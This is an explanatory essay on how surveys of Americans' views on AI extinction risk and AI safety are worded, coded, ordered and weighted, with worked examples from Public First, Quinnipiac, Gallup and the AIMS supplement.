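In September 2026, two pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival. Warnings about AI agents escaping their developers' control were in the news, and leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September and asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The answers that put the risk at moderate or higher were as follows.

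| Answer | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 63% |

A journalist who wants a single figure can add up the table's rows from the highest level of risk and stop at any row. Adding the rows down to "moderate" gives the figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which The Express Tribune rounds up to "about two-thirds". Stopping one row earlier would give a headline that just 37% see a significant risk or worse. The two headlines would give very different impressions of the same answers.

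The verb used to report an answer also matters. People told Public First how large they thought a risk was, and Common Dreams reported that they "fear" it. Landymore (2026) used a stronger word in its title, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Some of the people who called the risk moderate may be terrified, but others probably live with it as calmly as many Californians live with a moderate risk of an earthquake.

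The answer "almost certain" describes a probability, but "significant" and "moderate" could also describe how serious a danger is. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction might call that a significant risk because so much is at stake. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not, but far from certain, has no answer that clearly fits. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous if the question used the word "could", as The Express Tribune's report does. Some people may have meant that AI will almost certainly be capable of destroying humanity, not that it will almost certainly do so. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that one American in six regards extinction as practically inevitable.

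In the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI threatening human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all, which leaves about 2% without an answer. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) again reported this concern as fear.

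Quinnipiac's 73% is 10 points higher than Public First's 63%, but Quinnipiac asked about concern and Public First asked about the size of the risk. Someone who considers the risk less than moderate can still be somewhat concerned about it, and would then count towards the 73% but not the 63%. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that one of the polls was wrong, or that Americans had become much more alarmed in two weeks.

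YouGov's figures from the same month are a better test of the effect of wording, because YouGov and Quinnipiac both asked how concerned people were. With 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned, YouGov's total was almost certainly below 73%, even if nearly all moderates were concerned. Some of the difference may come from how the two pollsters find and question people. But YouGov asks about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which can concern people who fully expect humanity to survive.

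## Asking how much AI safety matters

In the AIMS supplement, 72.4% of people with an opinion agreed that AI safety is among the world's most important issues. But when the polling firm Gallup asked adults in September 2026 to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list, about 1% gave an answer related to computers or technology. This suggests that AI safety is not on most Americans' minds.

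These figures measure different things. Importance is how much an issue matters to people when a survey names it. Priority is where they place it when they have to compare it with other issues. Salience is how readily they think of it or act on it without being prompted. The safety item measures importance, even though it uses the phrase "one of the most important issues", because respondents didn't have to say which issues they ranked below AI safety and could have given the same answer about many other issues.

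### Importance when the survey names the issue

Some people may call any serious-sounding issue important. The supplement included a partial check on this, because respondents also rated a very similar statement about the welfare of AIs. Anthis and colleagues report that 29.8% agreed that this was one of the most important "social issues" in the world today. People who agree with every statement of this kind therefore can't make up more than 29.8% of the sample. Even if all of those 29.8% were such people, agreement with the safety item among everyone else would be

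(72.4 − 29.8) ÷ (100 − 29.8) = 61%.

The sum is approximate because the group with no opinion differed slightly between statements, but it makes acquiescence alone an unlikely explanation for the majority.

This is still an easy test to pass, because many people find the idea of AI welfare strange. They could reject that statement and still call every familiar issue one of the most important in the world. It would be better to compare AI safety with poverty, cancer or crime. If 90% of people agreed about each of those, AI safety's 72.4% would be near the bottom of the list.

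In the Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026, an even larger share, 91%, said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI (74% "very" and 17% "somewhat"), while 7% said it was not so important or not important at all. People can consider a precaution like this essential without giving it much thought or seeing it as a major issue of the day. "Guardrails" is also vague enough to suit almost everyone, because it leaves open what the rules would be and who would pay for them.

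Quinnipiac did mention a downside in another question, which asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows down AI development. The result was 86% in favour and 9% against. However, 53% in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and many of them might welcome a slowdown for its own sake. Asking whether people would accept higher prices or taxes in return for safer AI would be a harder test of how much safety matters to them.

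### Priority and the Center for AI Safety statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement calls for making extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elsey and Moss included it in their June 2023 poll, asking people both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and varying which question came first. They estimated that 59% of Americans agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. On the support question, 58% supported the statement, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral, so a few people evidently disagreed with the statement without opposing it.

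Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* points out that "alongside" is ambiguous, so the 59% isn't the share of Americans who consider AI as urgent as nuclear war. Some people may take the word to mean that the risks are equally important, others that they are in roughly the same class, and others only that AI belongs somewhere among the risks that governments work on. Someone who thinks AI deserves a tenth of the attention that nuclear war gets should disagree on the first reading but could agree on the last. Respondents could also call AI a global priority without giving up any other.

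To find out why people rejected the statement, Rethink Priorities put it to a new sample and asked them to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed. The researchers sorted the explanations from those who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could count towards several. The last column below is the percentage of them who gave each reason, multiplied by 31.2% to show how common the reason was in the whole sample.

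| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

Many of the people who named other priorities were objecting to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. These people may well want governments to make AI safer, so counting everyone who disagreed as unconcerned would be a mistake. The mistake might be worse with young adults, because Elsey and Moss expected the most disagreement among 18- to 24-year-olds, and in the follow-up 43.3% of the younger people who disagreed named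 other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older ones.

People who said AI wasn't a threat yet often seemed to see no need to explain why a future danger doesn't require work now, which Rethink Priorities found striking. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down text messages reliably. These people may have assumed that there would be time to respond later. They gave their explanations in 2023, and those who judged the danger by the AI they had used might judge it differently today.

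Only about 3% of the sample rejected the statement and gave human control of AI as the reason. People often write down just one of their reasons, so more than 3% must believe humans will control AI. But if that belief usually led people to dismiss the issue, more of them would probably have mentioned it. This helps explain why so many AIMS respondents could agree with both the control item and the safety item.

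Asking people to rank issues is a stricter way to measure priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement with AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health in importance (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). AI safety on its own might have ranked lower still, because "the use of AI" is a broader category.

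### The "most important problem"

The best-known measure of salience in the United States is a Gallup question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers ask it by telephone without offering answers, and Gallup sorts the replies into categories. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July. People can name more than one problem, so that month's percentages add up to 133%.

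Gallup has no category for AI, and the closest is "Advancement of computers/technology". The table combines the July results with the results for later months in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running record of the answers.

| 2026 | Computers/technology | Environment/climate change | All economic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 28% |
| February | under 0.5% | 1% | 25% |
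| March | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 32% |
| April | 1% | 1% | 32% |
| May | under 0.5% | 1% | 37% |
| June | under 0.5% | 1% | 36% |
| July | under 0.5% | 1% | 28% |
| August | 1% | 1% | 38% |
| September | 1% | 1% | 31% |

The 1% in August and September might be the start of a rise, but the change is too small to tell. In a sample of 1,200, half a per cent is six people, so two or three extra answers can move the result from "under 0.5%" to "1%".

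Some answers about AI may also be in other categories. Gallup could reasonably file "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, which got 1% in September, and another 5% of answers went into "other non-economic" problems. If all of these answers were about AI, the total would still be only about 7%. It could be higher if some people who complained about the cost of living were thinking of data centres and electricity bills, but hardly any of them would have meant AI safety.

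The political scientist Christopher Wlezien made the best-known criticism of this question in a 2005 article, *On the salience of political issues*. He argued that it confuses how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is at the moment. For example, Gallup found that 86% of Americans named an economic problem in February 2009, during the financial crisis, but only 10% did in January 2020. The economy probably still mattered to Americans in 2020, but fewer of them saw it as the country's biggest problem.

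The wording is especially unfavourable to AI safety because it specifies "this country" and "today". Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone in 2060 can still truthfully answer "inflation". The safety item also includes "today", but it covers issues in the whole world, and an issue can be important today because of what might happen later.

Many people can consider an issue important even if few name it when asked an open question. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, reports that when registered voters rated issues one at a time in October, 50% called the economy "extremely important" and 50% said the same of health care. When Gallup asked adults in September to name a problem themselves, 31% named an economic problem and 3% named health care. The future of democracy shows a similar gap. According to Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms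 for All Voters*, clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters called it very important to their vote. In Gallup's survey, 3% of respondents named elections or democracy.

The 1% for technology is good evidence that AI safety rarely comes to mind as the country's main problem, but people who care about it may still name something else. Climate change gets no higher a share, even after decades of campaigning and news coverage.

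### The 2026 midterms

An issue can also be salient by affecting what people do, and the congressional elections of November 2026 were a chance to look for such an effect. In polls before the vote, AI was well down the list of voters' concerns. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came far ahead of AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in Gallup's pre-election poll. The question format seems to make little difference to which issues come first. Napolitan News Service (2026) polls registered voters with both a list and an open question, and economic issues consistently come first in both. The format could matter more for AI, which British adults mentioned about half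 as often when they had to think of causes of extinction themselves as when they chose from a list.

Senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to matter much to voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in the spring which three issues would be most important to Americans in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, and AI and data centres together got 6%. The staff could have been wrong about voters, but their guesses matter because politicians who think voters don't care about an issue have less reason to act on it.

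These rankings can't show whether AI changed anyone's vote. If both candidates promise to regulate AI, a voter who cares only about AI has no reason to prefer either one. But an issue that hardly anyone ranks first can decide a close race. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap changes by 2 percentage points.

To detect such an effect, researchers could look at races where the candidates disagreed about AI, and compare voters who had the same party, voting history and views on the economy but different views on AI. They could also run an experiment that asks people to choose between invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and other issues vary at random. If people choose a candidate more often when that candidate favours strict safety rules, the candidate's support for those rules must have made the difference. The experiment shows what people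 would do if they knew where candidates stood, but many voters in a real election wouldn't know.

Local opposition to data centres is the most visible way AI has become a political issue, but it is weak evidence of concern about AI safety. EconoTimes mentions a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People can oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills without having an opinion on whether AI is dangerous. Even if data centres decided some local races, this wouldn't show that concern about AI safety decided them.

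### Concern without priority

Americans tell pollsters that AI safety is important but rarely bring it up themselves. One explanation is that the concern is shallow and people express it mainly because someone asked. Another is that the concern is real but more immediate problems take up their attention.

Trippenbach and colleagues favour something close to the second explanation. They argue that people find extinction hard to engage with because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and have no personal experience to relate it to. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling. A simple way to score a message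 is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A positive score means people picked the message as the best of the four more often than as the worst. Unlike a rating scale, this method doesn't let people call everything very important.

Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also scored well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of existential risk.

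This is useful evidence about campaigning but weaker evidence about what people believe. The aim was to find messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, and someone may be frightened of extinction but doubt that a petition would prevent it. The scores are also relative, so a theme can come last even if everyone cares about it. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject, and one unpopular message, about AI as a therapist, accounted for the mental health theme's negative average.

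The same paper does contain evidence that people's concern about AI is tied to nearer problems. In the five-country survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Americans' worry about work has grown since then. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The explanations that Rethink Priorities collected are also consistent with this, since "other priorities" was the most common reason for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement.

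If more immediate problems crowd out AI, people should mention AI more often when those problems recede. Gallup's monthly figures allow a rough test. Between June and July 2026, the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 36% to 28%, but the share naming technology stayed below 0.5%. Immigration rose from 9% to 12% and the government from 26% to 28%. In August, technology reached 1% while economic problems rose to 38%. The shares for technology are too small to rule out crowding out, but there is no sign in them that people turn to AI next when economic concerns ease.

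Crowding-out also does not easily explain why people worry so little about AI, since they can worry about several problems at once even if they can rank only one first. Elsey and Moss estimated in June 2023 that 68% of Americans worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, even though a majority agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. For many people at that time, the concern was probably shallow. It may have deepened since, and the simplest way to find out would be to repeat the same question.

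A survey could also test whether people's concern about AI safety is shallow, or real but crowded out by other priorities. Respondents could divide a fixed sum of public money among AI safety, health care, climate change and other causes, and then divide a sum twice as large. People whose concern is real should spend a good part of the extra money on AI safety, while those whose concern is shallow should spend most of it on the causes they had already chosen.

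## Answer scales, missing opinions and question order

Any survey's results depend partly on which answers people can give, how analysts treat those with no opinion, and the order of the questions. In the AIMS supplement, how analysts treated "no opinion" could by itself change whether most Americans appeared to believe that humanity will be able to control powerful AI.

### Counting people with no opinion

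On each of the three items, people could choose one of six answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or "no opinion". The published percentages leave out people with no opinion, so the share of everyone who agreed is

share of people with an opinion × (1 − share with no opinion).

The Sentience Institute reports that in the main 2021 AIMS survey, an average of 10.78% of respondents chose "no opinion" on items about AI being harmful, and 14.94% on items about banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the assumption that the 2023 items had similar rates.

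| Item | Agreed, of people with an opinion | Of everyone, if 10.78% had no opinion | Of everyone, if 14.94% had no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 57.2% | 51.0% | 48.7% |
| Extinction | 47.9% | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| Safety | 72.4% | 64.6% | 61.6% |

The safety item keeps its majority in both columns, but the control item loses its majority if more than 12.6% of people had no opinion, a share well within the range of the 2021 rates.

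Missing opinions also make the overlaps between items less certain. If the same people had no opinion on the control and safety items, at least 29.6% of those who had opinions agreed with both. But if 10.78% had no opinion on each item, and they were different people, the minimum is 15.6% of all respondents (51.0 + 64.6 − 100). For the control and extinction items, there might be no overlap.

Pauketat and colleagues did include all respondents in some of the supplement's other percentages, such as the 51.5% for concern about the end of the human race. This is 3.6 points higher than the reported agreement with the extinction item, but the gap is nearly 9 points under the table's first assumption.

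The same problem can create or remove differences between countries. *Appendix C* of Zhang and Dafoe's report on their 2018 survey compares Americans with Europeans on whether AI and robots require careful management. In the European Union 88% agreed and 5% didn't know, while in the United States 82% agreed and 12% didn't know. Among people who gave an opinion, however, 93% agreed in both places, so the 6-point gap came almost entirely from the larger share of Americans who didn't know.

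Excluding people with no opinion also raises the reported level of agreement more for unfamiliar subjects. In the 2021 AIMS survey, 3.98% of respondents had no opinion on items about the moral standing of animals, compared with 18.29% on items about protecting sentient AI and campaigning for it. If 60% of people with an opinion agreed with one item of each kind, 58% of all respondents would agree with the animal item and 49% with the AI item.

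Forecasts can be even more misleading. Pauketat and colleagues write that the American public expects sentient AI within two to five years, but in the 2024 survey only 35% said sentient AI was possible, while 25% said it wasn't and 40% weren't sure. The AIMS median forecast excludes people who think sentient AI will never exist and counts those who think it already exists as forecasting zero years. It therefore shows when people who expect sentient AI think it will arrive, but not how many Americans expect it.

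Percentages calculated only among people with an opinion are useful for showing how opinion divides. But a claim about what "Americans" believe should also count those with no opinion. Publishing the "no opinion" share alongside each result would let readers calculate both figures.

### Turning answers into numbers

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, describe the agree-disagree items as having six numbered answers and an unnumbered "no opinion", but Bullock and colleagues describe the same items as running from 1 to 7. Six answers can produce a seven-point scale if "no opinion" is counted as the midpoint. The Sentience Institute's researchers did this when calculating indices for the 2021 survey. They numbered the three "disagree" answers 1 to 3, "no opinion" 4 and the three "agree" answers 5 to 7.

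The 2023 supplement almost certainly used the same rule. Bullock and colleagues included 1,098 of the 1,099 respondents in their statistical models, which predict support for regulation from several indices at once. If they had dropped every "no opinion" answer, the models would have excluded anyone who gave it on every item in an index, and probably more than one person did. They also coded "not sure" as 4 on the yes-or-no questions. A respondent with no opinion on extinction is therefore missing from the 47.9%, but very probably counts as a 4 in the item's published mean of 3.86.

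For example, out of ten people, two might choose "disagree", six might choose "agree" and two might have no opinion. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean.

| Coding | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, "no opinion" left out | 4.25 | 1.30 |
| 1 to 7 without a 4, "no opinion" left out | 5.00 | 1.73 |
| 1 to 7, "no opinion" counted as 4 | 4.80 | 1.60 |

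The first mean is on a different scale from the other two, so a reader who mistook one scale for the other would think that opinion had changed. Between the second and third rows, the mean moves towards 4 because

new mean − 4 = (old mean − 4) × (1 − share with no opinion).

In the example, (5 − 4) × 0.8 = 0.8, so the new mean is 4.8. The spread usually shrinks too, but it can grow when the people with opinions give nearly the same answer. If all eight of them had chosen "agree", the standard deviation would be zero without the other two people and 0.8 with them, although nobody disagreed.

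Coding "no opinion" as 4 hardly affects the extinction item's mean, which is close to 4 anyway. If 10.78% had no opinion, everyone else's mean was 3.84 instead of the published 3.86, and their standard deviation was about 2.15 instead of 2.03, so people with an opinion were slightly more divided than the published figure suggests.

The Sentience Institute's researchers chose this coding because dropping people with no opinion would have left less data, and could have biased the results if those people differed from the rest. They acknowledge that it treats "no opinion" as a neutral answer. That suits someone who has thought about extinction and is evenly torn, but not someone who has never considered it or doesn't understand the statement.

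Other surveys offer both a neutral answer and "don't know". In Zhang and Dafoe's report, 28% neither supported nor opposed developing AI and another 10% didn't know (*Appendix B*). The AIMS agree-disagree items had no neutral answer, so people in the middle had to choose a side or say "no opinion". Since fewer than 20% on average chose "no opinion" on any group of AI items in 2021, many neutral people may well have chosen a side. The coding then exaggerates how far apart they are, because it counts the step from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" as two points but the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as one.

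### People who agree with everything

Some people agree with statements out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of objections. The usual test for this tendency, called acquiescence, is to show people a statement and its opposite. The supplement contained two statements that were nearly exact opposites, one supporting "government regulation that slows down AI development" and the other opposing it.

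On a seven-point scale, the answers of someone who treats these statements as exact opposites add up to 8. For example, a person who strongly agrees with one (7) should strongly disagree with the other (1). Bullock and colleagues report means of 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30. If the excess comes from people who chose "agree" on both, each of them has a total of 12, and the share needed to produce it is

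(8.30 − 8) ÷ (12 − 8) = 7.5%.

This estimate is rough. More people could have agreed with both statements than estimated, because those who disagreed with both would cancel some of them out. But some people may have agreed with both because they had mixed feelings, which Bullock and colleagues wanted to capture by asking about support and opposition separately. People can also easily notice that "support" and "oppose" contradict each other. Acquiescence could be more common on statements about human extinction, because many people have no firm view for their answers to contradict.

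If 7.5% of people would agree with anything, agreement among the others would be about 44% on the extinction item and 54% on the control item. These add up to less than 100%, so even this modest amount of acquiescence could explain why the published figures add up to more. It couldn't explain all of the larger overlap between the control and safety items.

The Sentience Institute's report on the 2021 survey considers whether acquiescence explains why so many people agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and protection. Its researchers were reassured that people also agreed with less flattering statements, such as that AIs may be harmful and should be subservient to humans. This is some evidence that people weren't just trying to sound kind, but it doesn't count against acquiescence, because people who agree with everything would agree with both kinds of statement.

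The supplement's attention check had a similar weakness. It told people to choose "Agree" if they were reading, so anyone who chose "Agree" on every item would have passed. A better check would have required people to choose "Disagree". The supplement also asked whether people had heard of three made-up names, including "Talos Systems". Researchers could use the published data to test whether people who claimed to know Talos Systems were more likely to agree with both the control item and the extinction item.

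Careless answers can make some survey results too low and others too high. Zhang and Dafoe asked 486 people which technologies on a list use robotics, and 38% failed to tick "social robots that can interact with humans". People whose completion times suggested inattention were more likely to miss such obvious answers. A careless person may tick too few boxes on a list but agree with too many statements.

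Many survey researchers prefer questions whose answers fit the subject. A survey can ask how likely it is that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, with answers from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely", instead of asking whether people agree that it will. It can ask how important AI safety is in the same way. These questions give people no statement to agree with, and the answers are easier to interpret. By comparison, someone who sees no chance of extinction and someone who sees a 40% chance can both disagree with the extinction item.

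A disadvantage is that answers about likelihood and importance are harder to average into one index. New answer options also may not remove acquiescence if the question still states a prediction, as Yahoo/YouGov's did.

### Arguments for and against a pause

The supplement included two versions of a question about whether people would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One version described the open letter from supporters of a pause, who feared "profound risks to society and humanity". The other described critics of the letter, who expected AI research to bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Anthis and colleagues report 69.1% support after the supporters' argument and 65.9% after the critics'.

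The difference of 3.2 points suggests that a sentence of argument has little effect on people's answers, but it may understate the effect. Pauketat and colleagues calculated both percentages out of all respondents, so everyone seems to have answered both versions. Someone who had just supported a pause might have repeated that answer to avoid seeming inconsistent.

Random assignment would avoid this problem but would need a larger sample. If half the respondents had seen each version, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 5.5 points, so a 3.2-point gap could easily have been chance. Because everyone answered both versions, the gap is probably real unless about 30% or more of them changed their answers between the two.

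The arguments also weren't equally strong. The supporters' version mentioned "more than 1,000 technology leaders", while the critics' version mentioned only "critics". People who read the critics' version still learned, or could have guessed, that somebody had called for a pause because of AI's dangers. A third version with no arguments would show whether the supporters' argument raised support, the critics' argument lowered it, or both.

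The comparison also can't measure acquiescence, the tendency to support whatever a survey proposes. Both versions ended with the same question, so people with this tendency would have supported the pause in both. To test for this, the survey could have asked a random half of the sample whether they would support or oppose letting AI companies continue without a pause.

### Questions that come first

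An earlier question can affect later answers by reminding people of a danger or making them want to seem consistent. To reduce such effects, Pauketat and colleagues randomized the order of the supplement's first five groups of questions: perceived risks, safety practices, AI development, awareness of existing AIs, and positive responses to AIs. Questions about the moral treatment of AIs and forecasts of advanced AI came later, followed by questions about science fiction, so that they wouldn't influence the earlier answers.

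Randomizing the order of questions spreads order effects across them but doesn't remove the effects. Suppose 40% of people agree with the extinction item when it comes first and 50% agree after reading about AI's other dangers. If half the sample sees each order, the published result will be 45%, which isn't the level of agreement under either order. Researchers can look for such effects by comparing people who saw a group of questions first with people who saw it last. With 1,099 respondents and five groups of questions, each comparison would have only about 220 people who saw the group first and 220 who saw it last, so a difference smaller than about 9 points could be due to chance.

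Randomization also can't remove any bias created by the survey's subject. Bullock and colleagues warn that the focus on AI risks and safety may have influenced people's answers. They argue that asking about the same attitudes in different words partly addresses this. Different wording helps with problems specific to individual questions, but if a survey about danger makes people more fearful, more questions about danger won't correct that.

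Some evidence of steering comes from three items on banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which had the same wording in the main AIMS survey and the supplement. Anthis and colleagues found more support for the bans in the supplement, which emphasized risk, than in the main survey, which emphasized morality. The difference in emphasis may not be the cause, because the surveys also had different samples. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary the framing systematically, which they could have done by randomly giving people either moral questions or risk questions before the three items.

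Definitions can have similar effects. The AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" included copies of human brains. Zhang and Dafoe defined AI as computer systems that do tasks usually requiring human intelligence, and gave each person five examples chosen at random from a list of 14 that included blocking spam and detecting plagiarism. Someone who has just read about spam filters may find human extinction from AI harder to imagine than someone who has just read about copied brains. Choosing the examples at random at least keeps any one example from influencing the whole sample.

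### Swapping "AI" and "robots"

The AIMS item on extinction refers to "AI", while the items on personal and national harm refer to "robots/AIs". Bullock and colleagues consider this mix of terms a strength because it covers many technologies. But if people fear robots more than software, differences in responses between items could come from the choice of term.

Zhang and Dafoe tested the effect of these words by randomly showing 2,000 Americans one of three statements about careful management.

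| Technology in the statement | Respondents | Agreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 667 | 84% | 11% |
| AI and robots | 656 | 82% | 13% |
| Robots | 677 | 82% | 10% |

The differences could be due to chance. If the words had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur about 15% of the time.

This result doesn't show that "AI" and "robots" are interchangeable in other questions. Hardly anyone rejects careful management, so the wording could make little difference. All respondents, including those who then saw only "robots", had also just read a definition of AI and answered a question about developing it. A statement that robots are likely to cause human extinction could get very different answers from the same statement about AI.

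Another of Zhang and Dafoe's experiments found that people associate the words with different machines. It asked random groups which technologies use AI or robotics. For industrial robots, 40% said they use AI and 68% said they use robotics. For virtual assistants such as Siri, the figures were 63% and 45%. People asked about "robots" may therefore be thinking of a factory arm, while people asked about "AI" may be thinking of a voice assistant, even if both want careful management.

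## Choosing and weighting the sample

Even well-worded questions give a misleading result if the people who answer them think differently from the rest of the public. Survey researchers try to recruit a sample that resembles the population, and then weight the answers to correct for the differences that remain. The AIMS supplement needed very little correction, which shows that its respondents had typical ages, incomes and so on, but their views on AI could still have been unusual.

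### Finding respondents

Pauketat and colleagues aimed to recruit about 1,100 people through iSay/Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other opt-in panels. People join these panels themselves, often after seeing an advertisement, and take surveys for small rewards. Anthis and colleagues explain that they recruited more people where necessary to meet quotas, which are targets for matching the census on characteristics such as age and income.

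Pew Research Center recruits at random instead. It draws addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mails each selected household an invitation for one adult to join its panel. Nobody can volunteer, but people can ignore the invitation. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey about AI in which 87% of the selected panel members took part. The response rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had ignored the original invitation or left the panel.

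Opt-in samples are much cheaper. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, paid Prolific users $0.30 each for a two-minute survey, plus a 33% fee to the platform. Pew Research Center pays an average of $11 per survey, according to its *Q&A*. At these rates, 1,099 responses would cost about $440 on Prolific and $12,000 at Pew, not counting Pew's letters and telephone interviewers. Pew's surveys are probably longer, which would explain some of the difference.

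Random recruitment usually gives more accurate results than letting people opt in. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three samples of each kind with government data on 28 subjects, such as smoking and employment. The opt-in samples were wrong by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the random ones by 2.6. But the random samples all overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples were within 3 points. People who agree to join a randomly recruited panel seem to be unusually interested in politics.

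There is no official count of Americans who expect AI to cause extinction, so nobody can calculate the same error for the AIMS items. Pew accepts that opt-in polls can measure the opinions of adults as a whole about as well as polls that recruit at random. Enns and Marshall (2026) go further in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that researchers should stop treating random recruitment as a sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, a survey firm that offers both kinds of sample.

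### Raking

The AIMS researchers weighted their sample by raking, which Pew Research Center describes as the most common weighting method in opinion polls. Raking adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time. Adjusting for education can undo the adjustment for age, so the software repeats the adjustments until the weighted sample matches the population targets on every characteristic.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 people in the sample were under 35, compared with 30% of adults in the country. Suppose 52 of the 100 have a degree, compared with 35% of the population. The first step corrects age with the same weights as before, 1.5 for people under 35 and 0.875 for everyone else. People with degrees now count as 53 out of 100, so the second step multiplies their weights by 35 ÷ 53 and everyone else's by 65 ÷ 47. This corrects education, but people under 35 now count as only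 28.5 out of 100, so the third step adjusts age again. The table shows how many people each group counts as after each step.

| Group | Respondents | 1. Age | 2. Education | 3. Age | 4. Education | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35, degree | 12 | 18.0 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1.04 |
| Under 35, no degree | 8 | 12.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 2.19 |
| 35 or over, degree | 40 | 35.0 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 0.56 |
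| 35 or over, no degree | 40 | 35.0 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 1.19 |

After four steps, both characteristics are almost exactly right. Each person's final weight is their group's last count divided by its number of respondents.

Raking needs only the population total for each characteristic. This was important for AIMS, which weighted on six characteristics. The categories Anthis and colleagues list for these have 4,320 possible combinations, about four for every respondent, so most combinations had nobody in them. But raking can give a combination the wrong share of the weighted sample. In the example, younger people without degrees make up 17.5% of the weighted sample, but their true share could be 16% or 19%.

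### Design effect and margin of error

Uneven weights make a result less precise, because it depends more heavily on a few people. The design effect measures this loss. If *n* is the number of respondents and *w* is each person's weight,

design effect = *n* × (sum of *w*²) ÷ (sum of *w*)².

Equal weights give a design effect of 1. The weights in the table give 1.20, so the effective sample size is 100 ÷ 1.20, or about 83. This means the 100 respondents provide about as much precision as 83 equally weighted people.

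The AIMS supplement had 1,099 respondents, a design effect of 1.02 and an effective sample size of 1,082. (Dividing 1,099 by 1.02 gives 1,077, but the unrounded design effect must have been about 1.016.) For a result near 50%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,082) = 0.0298,

or 2.98 percentage points. With equal weights it would have been 2.96, so weighting cost almost nothing. The margin is slightly wider for the three items, because their percentages leave out people with no opinion.

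The design effect was small because the sample matched the census closely before weighting. The largest gap was 3 points, for people with some college education but no degree. But panel members may still think differently from other people with the same characteristics. Suppose 48% of panel members agree with the extinction item, compared with 40% of other Americans who match them on all six characteristics. Because few Americans belong to these panels, a perfectly balanced sample would overstate agreement by almost 8 points, even though its design effect would be 1.

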